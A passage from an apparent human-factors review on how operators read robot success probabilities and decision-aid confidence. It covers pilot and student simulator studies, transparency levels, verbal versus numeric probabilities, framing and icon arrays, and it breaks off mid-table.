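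Feeling informed, feeling comfortable and predicting well were separate outcomes. The online participants felt better informed with each added kind of information, but the amount of information explained only about 1% of the variation in their comfort with letting the robot do the task. High success rates raised comfort, but failure descriptions did not. Someone who learns that a robot may push a pot off the stove has good reason to feel less comfortable, so this result is not an argument against including the descriptions.

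Only the estimated success rate improved predictions of whether the robot would succeed, and participants who had it were right 61.9% of the time. They would have been right about 66% of the time if they had always predicted success, because that was the average success rate across the 16 tasks. Predicting success for every task with a rate above 50%, and failure for the rest, would have raised their accuracy to about 76%.

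Part of the shortfall comes from the scoring. Sheidlower and colleagues inferred predictions from whether participants agreed with a statement of confidence in the robot. They counted agreement as a prediction of success and any other answer, including a neutral one, as a prediction of failure. A participant who read "60%" and sensibly chose the neutral option would usually have been counted as wrong.

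The estimates were also better than a real robot's would be, because the researchers took them from the recorded results and presented them as the robot's own. Participants divided almost evenly between those who preferred estimates (30) and those who preferred records from similar tasks (31), but none had encountered a robot whose estimates were systematically wrong. For 11 of the 16 tasks, the recorded success rate came from only five trials, and four successes in five are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 28% to 99%. Participants saw the counts beside the percentages, so they could have noticed how few trials there were.

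## Simulator studies of decision aids that show their confidence

Many decision aids recommend an action, such as which vehicle to send or how to respond to a fault, whereas a robot's estimate of its own success leaves that decision to the operator. An operator who knows only that an aid is right 70% of the time has to treat all its advice alike. If the aid also showed its confidence in each case, the operator could accept the reliable advice and question the rest. Pilots in a flight simulator made fewer errors with this information, but students choosing between uncrewed vehicles did not.

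### Pilots and icing

Ice on an aircraft's wings or tail can cause a stall. The usual recovery from a wing stall can make a tail stall worse, so the right response depends on where the ice is. A pilot close to landing has little time to find out where it is.

In an early experiment, 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display showing the icing condition, and nine had a command display showing what to do. Both displays helped when their information was accurate. When it was wrong, pilots with a display performed worse than pilots without one, especially if they had the command display or the type of icing was unfamiliar. The status display probably did less harm because pilots still had to choose a response, and might notice that the diagnosis didn't match how the aircraft was flying.

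McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether pilots would make better use of an imperfect icing aid if they could see its confidence. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence. Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, gives the overall reliability as 70% and describes the display as a line graph of the aid's confidence in the current case and the previous four.

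Pilots with the graph had significantly fewer stalls, estimated the aid's accuracy better, and were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. According to Price, the pilots without the graph made twice as many errors.

No group saw the current confidence alone, so the experiment does not show whether the pilots needed the history. Past confidence values are little help in judging the present case unless the aid's errors cluster in time. The history may have helped pilots learn how much the confidence varied, but training could also have taught them this.

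Some pilots always rejected low-confidence advice. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, report that the advice was right in 89% of high-confidence cases and 25% of low-confidence cases. Rejecting all low-confidence advice was therefore the right choice in 75% of those cases, but it meant rejecting correct advice in the other 25%.

### Students and uncrewed vehicles

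Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft obtained a different result with 131 students, who each planned 200 missions. For each mission, an aid recommended one of two uncrewed vehicles. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily the vehicle could be detected, and on route conditions such as rain. Participants had 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or choose the other vehicle. The aid was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had left out a relevant condition or miscalculated its effect.

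The researchers varied the aid's transparency, meaning how much it showed of the reasoning or data behind its advice. With low transparency, participants saw only the weight the aid gave each criterion. With high transparency, they also saw bar graphs of the scores it had calculated, with a symbol for every condition it had taken into account, so a missing symbol meant the aid had overlooked something. Each participant completed half the missions at each level.

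Separately, 67 of the participants saw whether the aid was "highly confident" or "somewhat confident" in each recommendation. They learned in training that these phrases meant 90% and 60%, and the figures were accurate. The other 64 participants saw no confidence information.

Without confidence information, high transparency raised the share of correct advice that participants accepted from 85% to 91%, but barely changed the share of wrong advice they rejected, from 72% to 73%. Weighting these figures by how often the aid was right gives 82% correct choices with low transparency and about 87% with high. Participants also decided about a second faster with high transparency and reported a lower workload.

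Confidence information had no significant overall effect on any measure. It raised the share of correct choices by about 1.5 percentage points with low transparency and did not change it with high transparency. On d′, a measure of how well people tell right advice from wrong, the two groups differed by 0.01. The 95% interval for that difference runs from about −0.31 to 0.29, which rules out a benefit as large as the 0.34 from high transparency, but not a small one.

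Participants did respond to the phrases. The table gives results for the group that saw them. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages.

| Confidence shown | Transparency | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct choices | If participants had accepted all advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat (60%) | Low | 85% | 74% | 81% | 60% |
| Somewhat (60%) | High | 89% | 75% | 83% | 60% |
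| Highly (90%) | Low | 89% | 62% | 86% | 90% |
| Highly (90%) | High | 93% | 67% | 90% | 90% |

When the aid displayed high confidence, participants decided faster and accepted more of its advice, whether right or wrong. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft suggest that the confidence information had little overall effect because the two phrases appeared equally often, so the extra acceptance in half of the missions offset the extra caution in the other half.

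The last column suggests that the drop in rejections of wrong advice is not the over-reliance it appears to be. If all mistakes are equally serious, a participant at low transparency would have done better to accept every high-confidence recommendation. The drop would matter more if accepting wrong advice could destroy a vehicle and rejecting correct advice only wasted fuel.

#### How much could confidence have helped?

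Confidence information could improve accuracy only slightly in this task. In practice missions without the aid, participants chose correctly about 83% of the time, so most of them were already more accurate than the aid. If a participant is right 83% of the time and makes errors unrelated to the aid's, the best policy without confidence information is to ignore the aid. With confidence information, the best policy is to accept all highly confident advice, which is right 90% of the time, and ignore the rest. This raises average accuracy by 3.5 points, to 86.5%.

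A participant who knows which of their own answers are guesses could gain more by using the aid mainly for those. But even to gain the 3.5 points, people must accept highly confident advice when it differs from their own calculation, and the participants often did not accept it.

### When people have little evidence of their own

Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, gave people much less chance to check the aid. Forty-one students saw a simulated radar image for one second, then a bar showing the aid's confidence (75%, 50% or 25%) that the image contained an enemy target. Each confidence level exactly matched how often a target was present when the aid showed it. Some trials had no aid.

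With clear images, participants reported a target in 77% of cases when the aid showed 75% confidence, 52% at 50% and 34% at 25%. Spain and Bliss interpret this as evidence that confidence information helps people adjust their trust. They also describe a drawback, which is that participants reported more targets that weren't there as confidence rose. At 75% confidence, they did so in 63% of the images without a target, compared with 36% without the aid.

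However, good decisions can also produce more false alarms. A person who has seen nothing useful in the image should always answer "target" when the bar shows 75% confidence, and will then raise a false alarm whenever there is no target. The published averages imply that participants were right about 70% of the time at both 75% and 25% confidence, but they would have been right 75% of the time if they had ignored the image and followed the bar. Their answers closely tracked the stated percentages, which does not maximize correct decisions.

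Half of the participants had read that the aid was an advanced expert system, and half that it was obsolete. With poor images, people reported more targets when they believed the aid was an expert, even though the confidence figures were equally accurate for both groups. At 50% confidence, for example, they reported a target in about 16 of 24 images with the expert aid and 13 with the obsolete one. With clear images, the description made no significant difference.

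Price tested confidence displays in a very different task, choosing a prescription drug plan with the help of a recommendation. Neither trust nor performance differed between people who saw the aid's confidence and people who did not. Price suggests that another figure may not help in a task that already requires many comparisons, because people have no attention left to process it.

### Three levels of transparency

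Much of the research on transparency uses a model that the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014, the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model. Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, set out the three corresponding levels of information:

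- Level 1 covers the system's current state, goals and plans.
- Level 2 adds the reasoning behind its choices.
- Level 3 adds what the system expects to happen and how uncertain that is.

A mission success probability belongs to Level 3. Boyce and colleagues tested the levels with 45 students who monitored a simulated robot accompanying soldiers. One group saw the robot's current status, a second also saw the areas that would help or hinder it, and a third also saw its projected status with the uncertainty. The groups did not differ significantly in workload or in how well they answered questions about the situation. On one questionnaire, trust increased during the experiment only in the second group. The results do not support adding projections and uncertainty, but with about 15 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. Participants also had no launch or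 routing decision to make, so the experiment could not test whether projections improve decisions.

Other experiments have been more favourable. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite work by Mercado and colleagues and by Stowers and colleagues in which a highly transparent aid also described uncertainty in the environment, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. This could help people accept correct advice more often. Such a message gives the operator a source of doubt to think about or investigate, whereas "60% confident" gives only the size of the doubt.

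The case for transparency in general is stronger. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) summarises a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, and also made people depend more on the automation. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) combined six experiments that used the vehicle task and found the same pattern. High transparency made people better overall at telling right advice from wrong, but they improved by accepting more correct advice, not by rejecting more wrong advice.

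One exception suggests that people check advice more carefully when they expect the aid to be unreliable. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, participants learned before each block of missions how reliable the aid would be. High transparency helped them reject wrong advice when reliability was low, but not when it was high. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft had therefore expected people who saw a low-confidence phrase to check the bar graphs, where they could find the error, but they found no such combined effect of the phrase and the graphs.

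### Information without a recommendation

Verification software often gives a probability without a recommendation. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, varied these two parts of an aid separately. In the vehicle task, 142 students planned 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. One group had no extra information, one saw the system's scores for each vehicle, and one saw both the scores and how the system had calculated them.

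The researchers thought that people without a recommendation might examine the information more closely and so benefit more from it. Participants without recommendations noticed errors in the information slightly more often than those with them (94% of the time compared with 93%), but chose the right vehicle less often (85% compared with 89%). The recommendations were right 82.5% of the time, so participants who had them outperformed both the aid and participants without it.

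The extra information significantly improved choices only when it came with a recommendation. However, its benefit did not differ significantly with and without a recommendation (p = 0.28), so the results do not establish that information needs a recommendation to be useful. The information also contained an error in about a third of the missions, and the effort of checking it may have cancelled some of the benefit. Reliable scores might have helped people who had no recommendation.

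Participants took an average of 14.2 seconds to make a correct decision without extra information, 19.9 seconds with the scores alone and 15.7 seconds with the scores and their calculation. They were probably faster with the calculation than with the scores alone because the symbols showed them where each score came from, so they didn't have to work it out.

### Letting operators ask for more

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested whether people use transparency better when they choose it themselves. The 73 participants in one experiment and the 88 in another could switch to the high-transparency display whenever they wanted. They switched on only 39% and 43% of missions, respectively, even though switching took no extra time. About a fifth never switched.

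People chose the fuller display more often for missions they considered difficult. They did not choose it significantly more often for high-stakes missions (40% compared with 37%), although a mistake on those missions cost them more of their bonus. Their decisions were no more accurate when they could choose a display than when they had either one all the time.

Almost everyone who had a summary in O'Brien and Arkin's experiment also opened the curves. But they judged only five missions each, while these participants completed 150. Operators who use a verification tool every day may open the details less often over time.

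### A warning about one aid among several

In *The effectiveness of uncertainty communication with varied automation reliability*, Devlin, Brown and colleagues (2022) studied 271 naval aviation trainees who supervised several simulated drones for 42 minutes. Three automated systems helped them, and the trainees did not know that some were more reliable than others. Halfway through, an alert warned them that the least reliable system might fail.

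Performance with that system then improved, but performance with one of the others got worse, and overall performance did not improve. The trainees may have shifted their attention to the system in the alert and neglected another. Practice and fatigue may also have contributed, since the comparison is between the two halves of the mission.

Devlin and colleagues conclude that a warning should name the specific system and mention possible side effects on the rest of the task. All the trainees received the same specific alert, so the experiment does not show that a general warning would have worked less well. But it is a reason to measure performance on the whole task when testing a confidence display, because a gain on one part of the task can hide a loss on another.

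### Why the results conflict

The icing experiment and the vehicle experiment differed in almost every respect that could affect the value of confidence information.

| | Icing | Choice of vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right at high confidence | 89% | 90% |
| Advice right at low confidence | 25% | 60% |
| Display | Graph with recent history | One of two phrases |
| Means of checking the advice | The aircraft's behaviour | All the data needed to solve the problem |
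| Time | Limited by the risk of a stall | 25 seconds, of which people used about 11 |
| Participants | Instructor pilots | Students |

The accuracy of low-confidence advice is probably the most important difference. In the vehicle task, even low-confidence advice was more likely to be right than wrong, so a person with no other evidence should have accepted all the advice whether or not the aid showed its confidence. In the icing task, low-confidence advice was usually wrong. If there had been only two possible responses and only these two confidence levels, a pilot who accepted all the advice would have been right 70% of the time, and one who did the opposite of low-confidence advice would have been right about 85% of the time. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft also point to this difference. An experimenter could test whether it matters by lowering the 60% level in the vehicle task to 25%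 and changing nothing else.

It also matters whether people can check the aid's advice. The students could solve each problem themselves, and did so quite well. Pilots often cannot see where the ice is, so the aid's confidence gave them information they could not easily get otherwise. The students' choices were final, but the pilots could change their response if the aircraft did not recover, and those who had seen low confidence were probably readier to do so.

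Confidence information may be more useful under time pressure because it shows people where to direct their attention. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft note that graded alarms, which distinguish a possible problem from a definite one, helped in experiments where people did two tasks at once. Showing the aid's certainty did not help in experiments by Bartlett and McCarley, where people judged the colour of dot patterns and had no second task. These results fit the idea, but no experiment has varied the workload in the vehicle task while showing confidence.

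The role of expertise is harder to assess. Instructor pilots know what a failing recovery feels like and can combine that knowledge with a doubtful diagnosis. But some of them simply rejected all low-confidence advice, a rule that requires no expertise and that students could have learned from feedback. Following it also required only the current confidence, not the graph's history.

### Applying this to a mission success probability

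The confidence shown in these experiments was the chance that a recommendation was right, not the chance that a mission would succeed. The robot from the worked example should launch if its success probability is above 0.714. If the true probability is equally likely to be 0.63 or 0.75, the average chance of success is 0.69, but the chance that launching is the better choice is 0.50. An operator who saw "Launch: 69%" would have to guess which of these chances the number referred to. If a tool gives both a recommendation and a probability, it should label the probability as the chance of mission success.

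Model confidence is closer to what the icing aid displayed, and the same test of its value applies. Suppose missions with a computed probability of 0.90 succeed 90% of the time when the model fits the conditions. If the success rate falls to 80% when the model fits poorly, the robot's operator should still launch, so a warning about the fit would not change the decision. If it falls to 50%, the warning should stop the launch. Designers can estimate these rates from past missions before deciding whether to put the warning on the main display. In the two main experiments, the aids' confidence levels matched their accuracy closely enough to be useful, and a warning about the model would also need to match the model's accuracy closely enough to be useful.

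An operator deciding whether to launch is usually more like the pilots than the students. Few people can work out for themselves how often a robot will slip or miss an obstacle, so operators have little to check the computed probability against. That makes useful information about model confidence more valuable. It may also make operators more sensitive to how the tool is described, as Spain and Bliss found with poor images. A label such as "formally verified" could make operators more likely to accept a probability from a doubtful model, though nobody seems to have tested this.

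Operators may not catch wrong advice even when the display shows the model's assumptions. A display could list the hazards in the model, such as wheel slip and unmapped obstacles, so that the operator can notice a missing one. The high-transparency display in the vehicle task used symbols to show what its model included, but participants rejected no more of the wrong advice. The list may make good decisions faster, but operators will probably need a specific warning when current conditions fall outside the model. It should appear without a click, since people often leave optional details closed even when the stakes are high.

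Recommendations helped students choose better, but wrong commands impaired pilots' performance more than wrong status information did. A recommendation about whether to launch also depends on assumptions about the stakes. An organisation that has agreed on a decision threshold could show the probability with the threshold marked beside it. The operator could then see which choice the probability supports and by how much, and still choose differently if the stakes that day were different.

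A graph of past values could also be useful during a mission in a way that it wasn't in the icing task. If the model is correct, the robot's predicted chance of success stays the same on average from one update to the next. For example, if the chance is 0.75, it rises to 0.83 nine times in ten, when the robot reaches the waypoint, and otherwise falls to zero, so the average is still 0.75. The probability can fall steadily during one mission through bad luck. But if it falls on average over many missions, the model is too optimistic, and the people who maintain it would see this in a record of the updates.

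## Laboratory studies of words, numbers and icons for a single probability

Operators often see only a single probability from a verification tool, shown as a percentage, a phrase or a symbol. Psychologists have compared these formats for decades, mostly using gambles and medical risks. In the gambling experiments, people did about as well on average with words as with numbers. But two people may take the same word to mean quite different probabilities, which matters when the true probability is close to the decision threshold.

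### Gambles described in words, numbers and pictures

*Processing Linguistic Probabilities* (Budescu and Wallsten, 1995) describes an experiment the two ran with Weinberg in 1988. Twenty people judged the chances shown by 11 spinners six times, using both words and numbers. The researchers then described gambles using either the spinner itself or each person's own best word or number for it, and participants bid for the gambles or rated them. With numbers, participants won 1.2% more and lost 4.7% less. Their bids, ratings and decision times were almost the same in all three formats.

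This was an easy test for words, because participants read only phrases they had chosen themselves. In a later experiment, one person saw the spinner and described the chance to another, who then placed a bid. Average bids and expected gains were again the same with words and numbers, but the variance of bids was 2.44 times as high with words as with numbers.

In a bidding task, bids that are slightly too high and slightly too low can cancel out, but in a launch decision, a slightly low reading of the probability can make an operator wrongly defer. Suppose operators who read "75%" act on values that average 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.03. With the worked example's decision threshold of 0.714, about 12% of them would wrongly defer. If a phrase had the same average meaning but 2.44 times the variance, about 22% would.

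Words can also change how much weight people give to the stakes. González-Vallejo, Erev and Wallsten asked people to rank gambles in which the larger prizes were less likely. When the probabilities were in words, the rankings tended to follow the prizes, and when they were in numbers, the rankings tended to follow the probabilities. Participants earned more money with each format in the sets of gambles where the feature it emphasised mattered more. Chang et al. (2024), in *Does counting change what counts*, argue more generally that people give extra weight to whatever has a number attached. A display that shows "75%" beside a written description of the consequences of failure may therefore lead operators to neglect those consequences.

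### What "likely" means to two operators

A membership function describes what a phrase means to one person. It assigns every probability a value from 0, if the phrase does not fit at all, to 1, if it fits perfectly. The values need not add up to 1, because they measure how well the phrase fits each probability, not how often that probability occurs. The table gives invented functions for two operators reading "success is likely".

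| Probability of success | How well "likely" fits, operator A | How well "likely" fits, operator B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 |

Averaging the probabilities, weighted by fit, gives 0.64 for operator A and 0.79 for operator B. With a threshold of 0.714, A would defer and B would launch after reading the same word.

Operator B might not even be consistent. Budescu and Wallsten propose that a person who has to act on a phrase ignores the probabilities that fit it poorly and picks one of the rest, choosing better-fitting values more often. If B ignores every value with a fit below 0.5, the remaining values are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and B would pick 0.7, and therefore defer, in 0.6/2.3 of cases, or about 26%. In a small test, the model's predicted choice rates were very close to the observed ones for nine of ten people.

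Real membership functions differ as much as these. When researchers asked people for the lowest and highest probability that a phrase could mean, the typical range was about 0.1 wide for "almost certain" and more than 0.5 wide for "possible". The shape of the function also varies between people. For about a quarter of people, "unlikely" fits better the closer the probability is to zero, while for two-thirds it fits best at some value above zero.

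An organisation could try to fix the meanings of probability words, as the US National Weather Service did for rain forecasts by limiting "chance" to 30%, 40% or 50%. But when forecasters trained in this scale read about medical events, they took "chance" to mean 39% on average for a twisted ankle being sprained rather than broken, and 18% for life-threatening effects from a flu shot. Their sense of how common each event was had influenced how they read the word. An operator who thinks robots are reliable may likewise read "a chance of failure" as a smaller number than a sceptical colleague does.

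Avalanche forecasters do not agree on "likely" either. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study in Scotland, 53% of forecasters and 54% of forecast users put "likely" at 50% or less when they answered with a frequency. Only 18% of the users who answered with a percentage did. The answer format therefore also affects the number people give, so a published table of what each phrase means depends partly on the questionnaire used to produce it.

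People tend to overestimate small risks that are described in words. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) combined ten randomised trials of written health information and found this effect for the verbal terms usually used for side effects. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 161 articles, rates the evidence for the effect as strong for the terms that the European Commission recommends. "Common", for example, officially means a chance between 1% and 10%, but readers take it to mean a much higher one. A display that called a 5% risk of losing the robot "common" would probably deter operators from launching worthwhile missions.

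### Format matters less than specificity

*Displaying uncertainty*, by Bisantz, Marsiglio and Munch, reports four studies. In the first three, participants bought simulated stocks using displays of the chance that each would be profitable. The displays used blurred and coloured icons, phrases, numbers or combinations of these, and divided the probability scale into steps that varied in number and size. Format made little difference to performance, but participants did better when the probability was shown more specifically. In the fourth study, participants produced membership functions for three of the formats. The functions were very similar across formats and people, and their shapes matched the intended meanings.

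That agreement is compatible with the research on phrases, because the participants were reading a designed set of symbols and phrases, which gives people more guidance than a phrase on its own. Other researchers have found that people agree more about phrases when they see them in an ordered list. A designer who uses symbols or phrases should therefore show the whole scale beside the current value.

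The worked example's stakes show why specificity can matter, and why a finer scale isn't always better. Suppose success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the display shows only which of several equal steps the probability falls in. An ideal operator, who launches whenever the step's average probability is above 0.714, would earn the following:

| Display | Average payoff per mission | Share of what the exact probability earns |
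|---|---|---|
| Two steps | 6.25 | 44% |
| Three steps | 13.9 | 97% |
| Five steps | 13.0 | 91% |
| Ten steps | 14.25 | Almost 100% |
| Exact probability | 14.3 | 100% |

Five steps do worse than three because the step from 0.6 to 0.8 includes both missions worth launching and missions worth deferring, whereas the three-step scale happens to have a boundary at 0.67, close to the threshold. With ten steps, the position of the boundaries hardly matters, which is useful when the designer doesn't know the stakes in advance. This suggests that a rounded percentage is specific enough for most launch decisions.

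In a large study by Witteman and colleagues that Ancker's team reviewed, people remembered whole percentages best and trusted a figure most when it had no more than one decimal place. The calculation may also be too imprecise to justify decimal places. For example, an estimate of 74.8% from 500 simulated runs has a 95% confidence interval from about 71% to 79%.

### 80% of what?

The set of cases a percentage refers to is its reference class, which weather forecasts often leave out. Gigerenzer and colleagues found in 2005 that some people correctly took "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" to mean rain on 30% of days like tomorrow, while others took it to mean rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area.

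"Mission success: 80%" can be misread in similar ways. An operator of a drone swarm with 40 parcels could read it as a forecast that 32 parcels will arrive, when it means that all 40 arrive in 80% of runs. Others could read it as the share of past missions that succeeded, or as the chance that the software is right. Budescu and Wallsten point out that a precise probability of a vague event, such as a "warm" noon, is meaningless, and "success" is just as vague until the display states the performance criteria.

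For the robot in the worked example, "Mission success: 75%" could become:

*In a model of this robot on this route, with up to three attempts, 75 of every 100 runs reach the goal within six minutes. Of the other 25, 10 fail before the waypoint and 15 fail after it.*

To save room, a designer might keep "75% of modelled runs" on the main display and put the rest of the longer version one line below. The word "modelled" reminds the operator that the figure is only as accurate as the model. Naming the route and the robot lets the operator notice a mismatch, such as when someone has swapped the robot since the calculation.

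The stated class may not be the right one, because today's mission belongs to several classes at once. The robot might succeed in 90% of all its missions, 75% of those on this route and 50% of those on this route in rain. The narrowest class matches today's mission best but usually has the fewest trials. Verification software can calculate a probability for a narrow class even when it has few trials, but the result then depends more on the model.

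### Frequencies for one probability, and for updating on an alarm

The case for stating a single probability as a frequency, such as "8 in 10", rather than as a percentage is weak, although people often recommend it. Ancker and colleagues rate the evidence as strong that a chance seems about the same size to readers whether they see it as a percentage or as a rate per 100 or 1,000. In *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, however, frequencies made side effects seem more likely than percentages did in three of four scenarios. The practical advantage of a frequency is that a missing reference class is obvious, since "8 in 10" sounds incomplete without a noun.

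Natural frequencies have a different purpose, which is to help people update a probability when they get new evidence. They are counts from a single group of cases, sorted first by what is true and then by what the evidence showed. Suppose a robot runs a self-test before launch. Three numbers describe the test:

- Base rate: 5% of robots have a wheel fault.
- Hit rate: the alarm sounds for 90% of robots with a fault.
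- False-alarm rate: the alarm sounds for 10% of robots without one.

If the alarm sounds, many people would say that the robot very probably has a fault. Counting 1,000 launches shows otherwise.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel fault | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| No fault | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Of the 140 robots with an alarm, 45 have a fault, or 32%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer from the three percentages: (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.32. The counts are easier to use because they already include the base rate, so the reader only has to compare 45 with 140. Frequencies such as "the alarm sounds for 90 in 100 robots with a fault and 10 in 100 without" would not help in the same way, because they come from two separate groups of 100 and the reader would still have to account for how rare faults are.

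In a 2017 meta-analysis of 35 articles, McDowell and Jacobs found that about 4% of people solved such problems when they saw probabilities and about 24% when they saw natural frequencies. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a review of how to communicate fracture risk, reports that doctors often misjudged what a positive test meant when they had conditional probabilities, and did far better with natural frequencies. Still, about three-quarters of people in the meta-analysis got the answer wrong even with natural frequencies. Weber, Binder and Krauss, in the collection *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2019), found that many people turned the frequencies back into probabilities before calculating.

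Software can do this calculation, so the operator shouldn't have to. The launch decision also depends on the chance of mission success rather than the chance of a fault. Suppose missions succeed 20% of the time with a wheel fault and 80% of the time without. Among the 140 launches with an alarm, 9 of the 45 robots with a fault and 76 of the other 95 would succeed, for a success rate of 61%. That is below the threshold of 0.714, so the operator should defer even though the alarm is probably false. Without an alarm, the success rate is 80% and the robot should go. The display should show the updated 61% and offer the table of counts to operators who ask why an alarm that is usually false should stop a mission.

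### Icon arrays

An icon array shows a probability as a block of small icons, for example 100 robots with 75 coloured to show 75%. Unlike a thumbs up or a blurred symbol, it lets people count the cases. It also shows successes and failures together, which is probably its main advantage over a percentage.

The format has modest effects on readers. According to Ancker and colleagues, a chance tends to seem smaller in an icon array than as a number, although several comparisons found no difference. Adding an array to a rate that is already displayed doesn't change how large the chance seems. A 4% risk seems larger when readers see only four coloured icons, without the 96 white ones for the unaffected cases, so a display that shows only the failed runs would exaggerate the danger.

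In *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, Ancker's team found that people can pick out the largest of several probabilities more easily when the coloured icons are grouped than when they are scattered. People also remember a probability better when the icons are human figures instead of blocks. Grouped icons would help an operator comparing probabilities for three robots, but the memory benefit of human figures matters little when the probability stays on the screen.

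It is less clear whether icon arrays improve decisions. Of six findings comparing the influence of numbers and graphics on health behaviour or intentions, four showed no difference and two showed a stronger influence for graphics. A stronger influence does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Arrays also take up space. One hundred icons can show the difference between 0.70 and 0.75, but a compact row of ten cannot show it exactly.

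### Success, failure and very small probabilities

People respond differently to "98% success" and "2% failure", even though both describe the same mission. In all 11 findings that Ancker and colleagues reviewed on good outcomes, such as a vaccine working, the outcome seemed more probable when the text gave the chance of success than when it gave the chance of failure. The evidence for bad outcomes is more mixed. In four of eight findings, a bad outcome seemed more probable when the text stated its chance directly. Framing can also change intentions, as people were more willing to choose a treatment after reading about survival than about deaths.

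A second kind of framing can have the opposite effect. People choosing between a certain outcome and a gamble are more likely to gamble if the description counts deaths instead of survivors. Suppose a human team would certainly save 200 of 600 people, while a robot has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. The expected number of survivors is 200 either way, but describing the first option as "400 people will die" makes the robot more attractive. A display that describes the robot by its successes and the alternative by its losses would therefore combine two biases towards launching the robot. Stating both successes and failures for both options, as in "98 of 100 runs succeed and 2 fail", avoids choosing a frame. This is a sensible precaution, but too few studies have tested it to show that it removes the bias.

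When failure is rare and very harmful, the display should show the chance of failure prominently because small differences in it can change the decision. If success is worth 100, failure -9,900 and deferring 0, the operator should approve a mission only when its probability of success is above 99%. A mission rated at 98% should be deferred and one rated at 99.5% approved, yet the two ratings look almost identical on a bar from 0% to 100%. As failures per 1,000 runs, they are 20 and 5, with the limit at 10.

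Designers should use the same denominator for probabilities that operators need to compare. If one robot fails in 1 of 40 runs and another in 1 of 25, a hurried reader may misjudge which is riskier. The comparison is obvious when the rates are written as 25 and 40 per 1,000. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, report strong evidence that people calculate differences more easily from rates like these than from "1 in X" figures. The "1 in X" form also makes a risk seem larger, an effect that appeared in 16 of the 22 findings that Ancker and colleagues counted. The cause is uncertain, but Savadori (2025) found that the effect did not depend on whether the risk was personally relevant or on how easily people could think of examples.

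Some readers attend to the number of failures and overlook the total, which researchers call denominator neglect. Such a reader would find 20 failures in 1,000 more alarming than 2 in 100. Evidence for this effect is inconsistent, and most of the better studies that simply changed the size of the denominator found no difference in how large the chance seemed. A denominator of 1,000 is therefore reasonable if the risks are small enough to need it, but the designer should not switch between 100 and 1,000 as the mission changes.

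Reporting a very small probability also requires enough evidence to support it. If 100 simulated runs all succeed, the 95% interval for the failure rate extends to 3.6%, which is too high to establish a success probability of at least 0.99. "No failures in 100 runs" is more accurate than "100%" and no harder to read.

### Patients, students and trained operators

Most of these findings come from people who had little reason to become expert at reading the display. Ancker and colleagues covered only studies of patients and other members of the public, published up to 2020. They also note that research on communicating numbers has mostly measured immediate reactions, such as how large a risk seemed, and much less often what people did afterwards. The gambling studies, many of which used students, measured decisions more directly, but with only a few dollars at stake.

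Trained operators see the same format every day and may learn what usually happens after a reading of 75%. That would probably weaken the effects of framing and of "1 in X" figures, which depend on a first impression. Experience sometimes helps with words too. Physicians agreed more closely than parents of young children on what verbal probabilities meant. But the results from weather forecasters show that people who learn what a word means for one kind of event may not be able to apply it to another. An operator who has learned what "good" confidence means for a ground robot could misread it for a drone.

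Operators will also get little feedback on the rarest failures. An operator who supervises 200 missions, each with a 1% chance of failure, has a 13% chance of seeing no failures. An operator who sees none may come to treat a 99% chance of success as certainty, so the display would have to keep the difference visible.

Operators also pass results on to other people. In a survey of 442 students, 65% preferred to give probabilities in words, but 70% preferred to receive them in numbers. People tend to interpret a verbal probability as closer to 50% than the speaker intended. If an operator reads "92%" and tells a commander that success is "very likely", the commander may therefore assume a lower figure. This misunderstanding would be less likely if the display included a short sentence with the number and its reference class that the operator could read aloud or copy into a message.

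## Laboratory studies of graphs for ranges and distributions

An operator who can extend a mission's deadline, or who has to tell another team how long to keep a corridor clear, needs to see the distribution of possible completion times, not just a single probability. Most experiments on graphs of distributions have used bus arrivals or fantasy sports rather than robots. People usually read probabilities most accurately when the graph let them count outcomes, but in some comparisons they made equally good or better decisions with a plain bell curve or a single sentence.

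### One mission in five graphs

Suppose a robot's completion times follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 minutes 30 seconds and a standard deviation of 45 seconds. Its chance of finishing within six minutes is 0.75. This is above the worked example's decision threshold of 0.714, so the operator should launch.

| Graph | Appearance | How to find the chance of finishing by six minutes |
|---|---|---|
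| Cumulative curve | A line rising from 0% near three minutes to 100% near eight | Read its height at six minutes: 75% |
| Density | A bell with its peak at 5:30 | Judge how much of its area lies to the left of six minutes |
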